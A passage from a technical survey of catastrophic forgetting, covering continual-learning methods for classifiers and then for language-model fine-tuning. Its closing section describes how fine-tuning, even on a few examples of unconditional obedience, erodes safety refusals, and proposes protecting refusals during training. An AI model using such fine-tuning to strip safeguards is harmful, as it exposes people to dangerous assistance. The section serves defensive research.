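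For one coordinate, let $\mu$ be the current estimate of the prototype, $\Lambda$ its precision (one divided by its variance) and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scatter. After $N$ images of the class with average embedding $\bar z$, the exact update is

$$\Lambda' = \Lambda + \frac{N}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu' = \frac{\Lambda\mu + N\bar z/\sigma^2}{\Lambda'}$$

With $\mu = 0$, $\Lambda = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, nine images that average 2 move the estimate to 1.8 and raise its precision to 10. Training goes as follows:

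1. Mix the new task's images with the stored ones.
2. For each batch, adjust the network so that images land near their own class's prototype and are improbable under the others.
3. Update the prototypes and the class frequencies with the exact formulas.
4. At the end of the task, store 200 random images from it.

To classify an image, the method computes its embedding and finds how probable that embedding is under each class's distribution. It multiplies each probability by the class's frequency and picks the class with the highest result.

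The stored images are essential because the network that produces the embeddings keeps changing. The Bayesian update retains a prototype's earlier position, but an old prototype is useless if the network no longer maps old images near it. The table gives Kessler and colleagues' class-incremental results over ten runs, with standard errors.

| Method | Stored images | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
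|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | No | 33.0 ± 0.1% | 32.8 ± 1.3% |
| VCL with coreset | Yes | 53.0 ± 18.6% | 61.1 ± 17.0% |
| HIBNN | No | 85.5 ± 3.2% | 43.7 ± 20.2% |
| FROMP | Yes | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| S-FSVI | Yes | 92.9 ± 0.2% | 80.6 ± 0.4% |
| Prototypes | Yes | 93.7 ± 1.1% | 82.7 ± 1.7% |

VCL scored 97% or more on Split MNIST with separate heads in several earlier comparisons. The 2022 thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* suggests that such gaps arise because separate heads amount to several functions that share some weights, and a network can do well on all of them without learning the correct posterior for the combined data.

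Prototypes and S-FSVI score the same within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10, prototypes trained in 384 seconds and scored 55.8%, while S-FSVI took 44,434 seconds and scored 50.9%. But much of the prototypes' 93.7% on Split MNIST may be due to the stored images. Li and colleagues got 90.7% on Split MNIST from an ordinary softmax classifier that replayed 1,000 stored digits, as many as the prototype method stores over five tasks. The networks differ, so the three-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the prototypes add.

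HIBNN is the exception because it stores nothing. It is a Bayesian network with separate heads, and it infers the task from the uncertainty of its predictions. This works well on images of digits but fails on images of clothing, with enormous variation between runs.

### BGR without task labels

Chen and colleagues write that applying BGR directly to class-incremental learning "cannot yield a good result", but report no accuracy for it. They then added the generative loss to iTAML, a method that stores old examples and trains the network to adapt quickly to each task. Accuracy on Split MNIST rose from 97.8% to 98.4%.

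That removes about a quarter of the remaining errors, or 60 of the 10,000 test digits. The gain is real if it holds up, but Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or other datasets. They also describe adding only the generative term, without the distribution over the weights, so the result is weak evidence about BGR as a whole. iTAML already reached 97.8% without the term, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from its memory.

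Chen and colleagues don't explain why BGR fails alone. With a single head, the label loss lowers the scores of old classes, as it does in any classifier. Separate heads avoid this, but their scores can't be used to choose between heads, because neither loss fixes the level of one head's scores relative to another's. Suppose one head gives an image a score of 2 for class 0 and 0 for class 1, and another gives it 3 for class 2 and 1 for class 3. The highest score is for class 2. Adding 5 to every score the first head gives to any image changes neither its label probabilities nor its model of the images, but the highest score is then for class 0.

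### A normalised model of each class

A generative model whose probabilities are properly normalised doesn't have this problem. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning With Generative Classifiers*, propose learning how probable an image is under each class and choosing the label with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Suppose 1s and 7s are equally common, and an image has a density of 0.006 under the model of 1s and 0.002 under the model of 7s. Bayes' rule then gives "1" a probability of 75%, even though each model was trained without the other digit's images. Each model's density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so a model that gives high density to 1s has to give low density to most other images. This constraint replaces the comparisons between classes that an ordinary classifier learns from.

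If each class has its own model, learning the digit 7 can't damage the model of the digit 1, and no replay is necessary. However, the system grows with every class, which breaks the fixed-size rule that Chen and colleagues follow. A poor density model will also pick the wrong class, even without any forgetting.

Xing and Yau (2025), in *Continual learning via probabilistic exchangeable sequence modelling*, use one model for all classes. Their method, CL-BRUNO, relies on a normalising flow, a network that transforms data into simple noise and can run in reverse. If $z = f(x; t, y)$ is the noise for a data point with task $t$ and label $y$, its density is exactly

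$$p(x \mid t, y) = p(z)\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x; t, y)}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last factor corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space at that point. Running the flow in reverse generates data. When new classes arrive, the method works in four steps:

1. Generate examples of every earlier task with the old flow.
2. Train the flow to give high density to the new data and to the generated examples.
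3. Penalise any difference between what the old and new flows generate from the same noise.
4. Classify by comparing densities, and if the task is unknown, estimate it by summing the densities over each task's labels.

For CIFAR-100, the flow models the 512 features that a residual network extracts from each image. Xing and Yau trained that network on the first ten classes only and then froze it. They compared methods after ten batches of ten classes:

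| Method | Stored images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | No | 9.2% |
| Learning without forgetting | No | 14.5% |
| FeTrIL, which keeps a vector for each class | No | 18.7% |
| NPCL, a replay method | 500 | 19.8% |
| CL-BRUNO | No | 21.2% |

EWC again scores about what a network would get by recognising only the last ten classes. CL-BRUNO does better, but Xing and Yau don't report the variation between runs, and NPCL stored only five images per class. Their memory argument is also weak. They compare 1.39 million extra parameters for CL-BRUNO with 1.54 million numbers for the stored images, but a pixel value fits in one byte, while a parameter usually takes four.

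CL-BRUNO also reached 94.7% on MNIST pairs, in a test that Xing and Yau label task-incremental. EWC scored 44.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two known digits. The test was probably harder than a task-incremental one, or something went wrong with EWC.

### Whether replay is necessary

Van de Ven and Tolias wrote in 2019 that replay "might be an unavoidable tool" when the network isn't given the task's identity. That was a fair reading of their results. Lesort and colleagues' argument supports the weaker claim that a method needs some information about the old inputs. Stored images provide this information, but so can a prototype or a density model.

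| Method | Keeps real old examples | Replays generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, synaptic intelligence, plain VCL | No | No |
| Li and colleagues' energy model | No | No |
| Kessler and colleagues' prototypes, S-FSVI, FROMP | Yes | No |
| iCaRL, and iTAML with Chen and colleagues' term | Yes | No |
| Generative replay, CL-BRUNO | No | Yes |
| One generative model per class | No | No |

Sources disagree on whether generative replay satisfies a ban on keeping data. Xing and Yau recommend CL-BRUNO where privacy matters because it keeps no samples, but *MIST* (2026), which concerns tables of financial and medical records, counts generative replay among the methods that break such a ban. Anyone with a legal duty to delete records should settle this before choosing a method.

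On the evidence so far, replay isn't strictly necessary, but the methods that work without it rely on pretrained or frozen features. Li and colleagues' energy model scored 30.3% on CIFAR-100 with no stored images, while a softmax classifier that replayed 2,000 stored images scored 28.6%. Both had convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10. FeTrIL and CL-BRUNO freeze a feature extractor after training on the first classes. Methods that attach small trainable parts to a large pretrained network also do well, but *DRDN* (2026) notes that they perform much worse without the pretraining.

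Pretraining probably helps because it brings many classes together in one dataset, which provides some of the comparisons that a sequence of tasks leaves out. A network that can already tell animals apart can separate cats from dogs even if it is later trained on them months apart. Someone who can't keep old data and won't know the task at test time would therefore do best to freeze most of a pretrained network and keep a prototype or density model for each class. EWC on the same pretrained network would not be enough, as *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* found.

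## Keeping abilities in large language models

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, costs too much to repeat for every new ability, so developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as medical papers, Korean text or sample conversations. Like the digit classifiers, the model can lose old abilities during fine-tuning.

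The usual tests for catastrophic forgetting don't suit large language models well. Pretraining text isn't divided into tasks, and most companies don't publish it. Nobody has a full list of what a language model can do, so researchers can't measure its accuracy on every old ability. Instead, they check a few general benchmarks or measure how much the loss on ordinary text has risen, so they may not notice when a model loses an ability they didn't test.

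The missing text is also a problem for EWC, which computes its importance scores from old examples. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) leaves EWC out of its comparison of methods for this reason. Other researchers compute the scores on public text that resembles the original.

### A Bayesian penalty on low-rank updates

Fine-tuning often leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each large weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

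$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it has 4 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they have 64,000 weights. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

The product $BA$ can still change every output. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, therefore add a penalty derived from the Laplace approximation, the same Bayesian argument that leads to EWC. They compute importance scores for $A$ and $B$ on substitute text, then fine-tune with a quadratic penalty on moving away from their starting values. When they fine-tuned a Llama model for mathematical reasoning, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the new task and on old ones than methods that ignore the curvature of the loss, even with very little substitute text.

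The penalty still describes the loss at a single point. Because $B$ starts at zero, changing $A$ alone has no effect on the outputs there. The Fisher information of $A$ is therefore zero, and the simplest version of the penalty restrains only $B$, although $A$ affects the outputs as soon as $B$ has moved.

Bayesian regularisation against forgetting therefore exists for language models, in the form closest to EWC. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes LoRA probabilistic for a different purpose, and tests the model's accuracy on question sets unlike its training data, which doesn't measure forgetting. LSEBMCL, the energy-based method mentioned earlier, relies on a separate generator, so it is closer to replay than to BGR.

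A language model needs BGR's extra term less because it already models its inputs. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the softmax normalises the distribution over each next token, so training needs no sampler. If learning to generate the inputs were enough to protect old abilities, language models should forget very little.

### One hundred sets of questions

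Large language models forget a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with about 4 billion weights, on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. They then asked it all the questions again without telling it which set each came from. They ran the experiment with random strings of symbols, with facts about invented people and places, and with real questions that the model had got wrong in five attempts. The loss covered the questions as well as the answers, so the model was also learning to generate its inputs.

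They compared these methods with the same model, LoRA rank and number of passes through the data:

- Online EWC uses a single penalty, with the scores of all earlier sets added together.
- Distillation penalises changes in the model's predictions on the new questions, as learning without forgetting does.
- Self-generated replay has the previous version of the model produce 300 texts before each new set, then trains the new version to match the old one's predictions on them.
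- Merging adds $BA$ to the frozen weights after each set and starts a new pair of matrices. Plain training keeps using the same pair.

The table gives the percentage of all answers that the model still got right at the end, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Online EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
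| Synaptic intelligence | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Merging | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Distillation | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Self-generated replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Replay and merging | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence, distillation, replay and merging | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 |

A model that remembered only the last set would score 1%, so plain training kept almost nothing, and neither penalty did much better. The search for good settings varied the strengths of distillation and replay but used a fixed strength for each penalty, which is a weakness because the best $\lambda$ varies widely. A larger $\lambda$ would not necessarily help, because EWC already interfered with learning. On the random symbols, its accuracy on each set straight after training averaged 86%, compared with 97% for plain training, and varied widely between runs.

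Combining a penalty with merging creates another problem. After a merge, the matrices $A$ and $B$ are reset, but the stored importance scores stay attached to the same rows and columns, so a score that described a useful weight in the old $B$ now restrains an unrelated weight in the new one. On the random symbols, synaptic intelligence helped less when the model also used merging, which fits this explanation. On the other two datasets the mismatch did no measurable harm.

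Replay and merging gained far more together than separately. On real questions, their separate gains add up to 13.9 points, while the combination gained 46.9. One likely reason is that, without merging, a single pair of rank-32 matrices has to hold everything from all 100 sets, while merging alone removes that limit but does not protect what the model has already learned. Even the best combinations only slow the forgetting. With plain training, accuracy on a set fell by half after one or two further sets, and with the strongest combination for each dataset, this took 19 to 44 sets.

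The model also lost abilities unrelated to the questions. Before the experiment, it averaged 69.4% on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. After training on the invented facts, the version with replay, synaptic intelligence and merging averaged 13.0%. With O-LoRA in place of merging, the average was 26.8%. O-LoRA keeps a separate pair of matrices for each task and discourages overlap between the pairs. The replayed texts imitated the question sets, so the training did not rehearse general knowledge.

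### Penalties on shorter sequences

EWC does better when there are fewer tasks. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model of the same family, again with LoRA. The first sequence had five text classification tasks, the second had 15 tasks, and the third had 15 instruction-following tasks. The replay methods could store 2% of the old examples. The table shows the average final score over all tasks.

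| Method | Five tasks | Fifteen tasks | Instruction tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| EWC | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| O-LoRA | 59.4 | 54.1 | 23.7 |
| Simple replay | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

On the instruction tasks, EWC nearly matched simple replay without storing any examples. The tasks probably have more in common than 10,000 unrelated facts do, which leaves more solutions near the old weights. On the other two sequences, replay did much better than EWC.

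FOREVER combines replay with a weight penalty. It measures how far the weights have moved in total, counts the movement over the first 24 steps as one "day", and replays stored examples after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 such days, and so on. During replay, it penalises the squared distance from the weights at the end of the previous task, and strengthens the penalty when the weights have been changing quickly.

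### Using the Fisher information to choose the data

Someone adding medical knowledge to a model usually has far more medical text than they can train on. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher information to choose documents rather than to constrain the weights. It estimates the Fisher scores from general web text, then computes the gradient that each candidate document would produce.

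The method rescales each gradient in two ways, by the square root of each weight's Fisher information and by the inverse of that square root. If one weight has a Fisher information of 4 and another 0.25, the first rescaling doubles the first weight's gradient and halves the second's, and the other rescaling does the reverse. The method then picks documents whose rescaled gradients are large and point in different directions, to avoid choosing many with the same effect.

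TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, was trained on 4 billion tokens of medical text. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, on two sets of medical questions and the average loss on five general benchmarks.

| Method | Change on medical questions | Loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | +0.2 | 3.5 |
| Random documents and EWC | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Replay of general text | −2.6 | 0.9 |
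| Documents chosen with the Fisher information | +5.5 | 0.4 |

EWC cut forgetting by more than half. Zhao and colleagues write that it also severely reduced learning, but its score on the medical questions differs from that of random selection by only 0.6 points, and each score has an uncertainty of two to four points. Their own method did better on both measures. With it, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gained 4.4 points on medical questions and lost 0.1 on general ones, compared with a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 2.5 with random documents. They didn't test EWC on this larger model.

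Why the method works is less clear. It is meant to select documents that leave important weights alone, yet its formula favours documents with large gradients on those weights. The Fisher information squares the gradients, so it doesn't show whether a document would strengthen or damage an old ability. Perhaps training on medical documents that use the important weights tends to rehearse general skills such as grammar and reasoning. This part of the method does matter, because removing it in the ablation raised the loss on general benchmarks from 0.4 to 5.0 points.

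Zhao and colleagues also report that training on 1 billion selected tokens beat training on 10 billion tokens with replay. This comparison counts only the training tokens, not the gradient computation needed to score every candidate document, including those the method rejects.

### Tokens that the new text never uses

Han and colleagues tested which part of the network causes the forgetting, a question neither kind of Fisher method addresses. They froze one group of weights at a time during further training and measured how much this reduced forgetting, defined as the rise in loss on English and computer code. They used several models, mostly with Korean as the new training text.

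Of the changes that did not impair learning, freezing part of the output embeddings reduced forgetting the most. The output embeddings are the weights of the last layer, which has one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of $w_t$ and the hidden state $h$. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and the models learned Korean just as well. The sixth and smallest model had collapsed at its usual learning rate. Freezing the input embeddings with similarly small gradients made almost no difference.

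The cause resembles the push on absent classes in class-incremental learning. For a position whose correct next token is $y$, the gradient for the vector of token $t$ is

$$\left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\right)h$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability and the bracket equals 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. A token that never occurs in the Korean text is never correct, so every position pushes its score down a little. These gradients are tiny, and plain gradient descent would hardly move the vector. Adam does move it, because it divides each weight's average gradient $\hat m$ by the root of its average squared gradient $\hat v$:

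$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

If the gradients are small but always point the same way, the two quantities are about equal and the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate $\eta$ at every step. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero and is normally $10^{-8}$.

Han and colleagues raise $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ only for the output embeddings. A weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ then moves by about 1% of the learning rate instead of 99%. A weight that is learning from the new text, with a gradient of $10^{-3}$, still moves by 91%. The change needs no old data or extra memory and takes one line of code.

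They tested it on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. In seven of them, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without making the model learn less Korean. The lower end of that range is slightly too high, because the average reduction for Pythia-410M was 43.8% over three runs but 32.7% over six, and two of the six runs gained little and learned less Korean. In the largest model, the loss on old text rose by 0.035 instead of 0.101. On OLMo 2 1B, the new $\epsilon$ removed 43% of the forgetting, replay of 1% old text removed 38%, and both together removed 74%.

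The finding has clear limits:

- It depends on the vocabulary of the new data. On Alpaca, a set of instructions in English, the change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, most of which came from the middle layers. Slowing those layers as well can cost new learning, because the same weights hold old and new abilities.
- It fails at high learning rates. At the rate that taught Pythia-160M the most Korean, the model collapsed, and the change made its forgetting 22% worse.
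- It applies only to optimisers that rescale each weight separately, as Adam does. Muon, a newer optimiser, works differently.
- It has to act during training. Undoing the drift of the output vectors afterwards recovered less than 5% of the forgetting.

The last result seems to conflict with the result of Palit and colleagues, who restored many facts by removing one component from the change in every weight matrix. But Palit and colleagues edited the whole network after 80 training steps, while Han and colleagues edited only the output vectors of absent tokens, after far more training. By then the rest of the network had probably adjusted to the drift, so removing the drift did new damage.

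Counting tokens before training can indicate which kind of forgetting to expect. Han and colleagues compute the share of positions in old text whose token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. The share can rank datasets by forgetting for one model, but it doesn't predict how much a given model will forget.

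### The alternatives on one model

Han and colleagues also tried the common methods that need no old data, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and the same 40 million tokens of Korean. Both columns are relative to ordinary further training.

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in Korean learned |
|---|---|---|
| Higher $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Uniform penalty on weight changes, weak | 11.2% | −1.3% |
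| Uniform penalty on weight changes, strong | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| Distillation from the original model | 96.5% | −95.3% |
| Much lower learning rate | 98.8% | −53.8% |
| Freezing the lowest six blocks | −2.5% | −11.4% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 12.0% | −27.1% |

Distillation prevented nearly all the forgetting, but only because it kept the model from learning almost anything new. The comparison allowed no old data, so distillation presumably trained the model to keep its old predictions on the Korean text, where they had to change for the model to learn.

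LoRA also gave poor protection against forgetting. It forgot slightly less than ordinary training but learned much less, and part of its benefit came from leaving the output layer frozen. When Han and colleagues let that layer train at the same learning rate, the loss on old text rose by 2.82 instead of 0.12. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 205 million weights on web text and then trained it on mathematics, and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. Earlier studies that Sliwa and colleagues cite often found that LoRA forgets less, so the outcome seems to depend on the learning rate, the rank and the data.

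### Replaying the model's own text

A language model can generate its own data for generative replay, whereas an image classifier needs a separate generator. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the new training and use it to generate text. They then train the model with the loss $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$, where $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the new model's predictions on that text. This penalises the new model for moving away from the copy.

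Ordinary training on the generated text has the same aim. With $p_{\text{old}}$ for the copy and $p_{\text{new}}$ for the model in training,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(x) - \log p_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, and the second is the usual loss on text drawn from the copy, so both versions have the same gradients on average. But the KL version compares whole probability distributions instead of one sampled token at a time, so its gradients are less noisy, and it worked better in practice.

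In a small test, a network with 2 million weights was trained to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000. With plain training, learning each new task erased the network's ability to do the earlier ones. With self-generated replay, the network forgot nothing. In the experiment with web text and mathematics, self-generated text protected the model as well as real pretraining text did.

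Generating replay text is harder with models trained to hold conversations, because they learn to answer requests rather than to produce them. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that opens a text. The model produced text like its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated this drop, whether it used the model's own text or public text from another model's training data. Ordinary training on the public text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn that text too.

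Replay also saves time, because it let the model train at a high learning rate with little harm.

These experiments mostly added one new ability to a small model, and the results don't carry over to long sequences of new material. In the Zhang and colleagues experiment, self-generated replay alone kept only 4% to 13% of the answers. By the last set, the model had up to 9,900 old facts to rehearse and only 300 generated texts to rehearse them with. Each version of the model also learned from the previous version's imitations, so errors could build up as they do in a chain of image generators. Replay also can't add capacity, and the small model that Marek and colleagues had trained close to its limit still lost English ability as it learned Spanish.

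### Rewarding the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the answers it should give, while reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods by teaching Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct new tasks in mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after ordinary fine-tuning, most steeply in mathematics.

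The two losses differ in where the answers come from:

$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{given answers}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, and $A(x,y)$ is positive for answers with above-average reward and negative for the rest. Reinforcement learning samples from the model, so it can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes, which keeps the new predictions close to the old ones.

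Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even label counts as correct for an even digit. If the network sees an image of a 4 and assigns 60% probability to "4", 10% to the other even digits and 30% to the odd ones, the nearest correct solution drops the odd digits and rescales the rest, which raises "4" to 86%. Labelling every even digit "0" is equally correct but requires a much bigger change. Fine-tuning the network on the nearest correct labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the size of the change seems to matter more than the training method.

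They measured this change as the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. It predicted forgetting closely in the small network ($R^2 = 0.96$) and less closely in the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). Because it needs no old data, it is a useful warning sign during fine-tuning. Like learning without forgetting, however, it compares the two models' outputs only on new inputs, so it may miss forgetting when the new data are very unfamiliar.

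Reinforcement learning also can't teach something the model would never guess. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each random answer has four characters from an alphabet of 62, which allows about 15 million possibilities, so a model that guesses would almost never earn a reward. New facts and new languages need examples, and the options for limiting forgetting are then replay, penalties and changes to the optimiser.

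### Losing safety training

Companies teach their language models to refuse dangerous requests in the last stage of training, with much less data than in pretraining. Marek and colleagues list safety among the things fine-tuning can damage, citing a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and others that found this happens even when the people doing the fine-tuning don't intend it. A few examples can be enough if they teach the model to obey any request, as the ten examples of unconditional obedience did in Zheng and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment.

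A penalty that preserves general knowledge may not preserve refusals. The penalty experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues measured recall, general benchmarks and language tasks, so they don't show whether refusals survive. Importance scores computed on web text mostly reflect which weights matter for predicting web text, where refusals are rare. A developer who wants EWC to protect refusals should compute the scores on refusals. The exact Fisher information is preferable for this because the model is usually confident about refusals.

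Self-generated replay has the same gap. Given a blank prompt, the model produces articles and code, and it can keep all its old predictions on those while it stops refusing dangerous requests. Adding dangerous requests to the replay set, with the original model's refusals as targets, would close the gap without access to the original safety data. Whichever method developers use, they should test the model on the same set of requests before and after every round of fine-tuning, even when the training data have nothing to do with safety.
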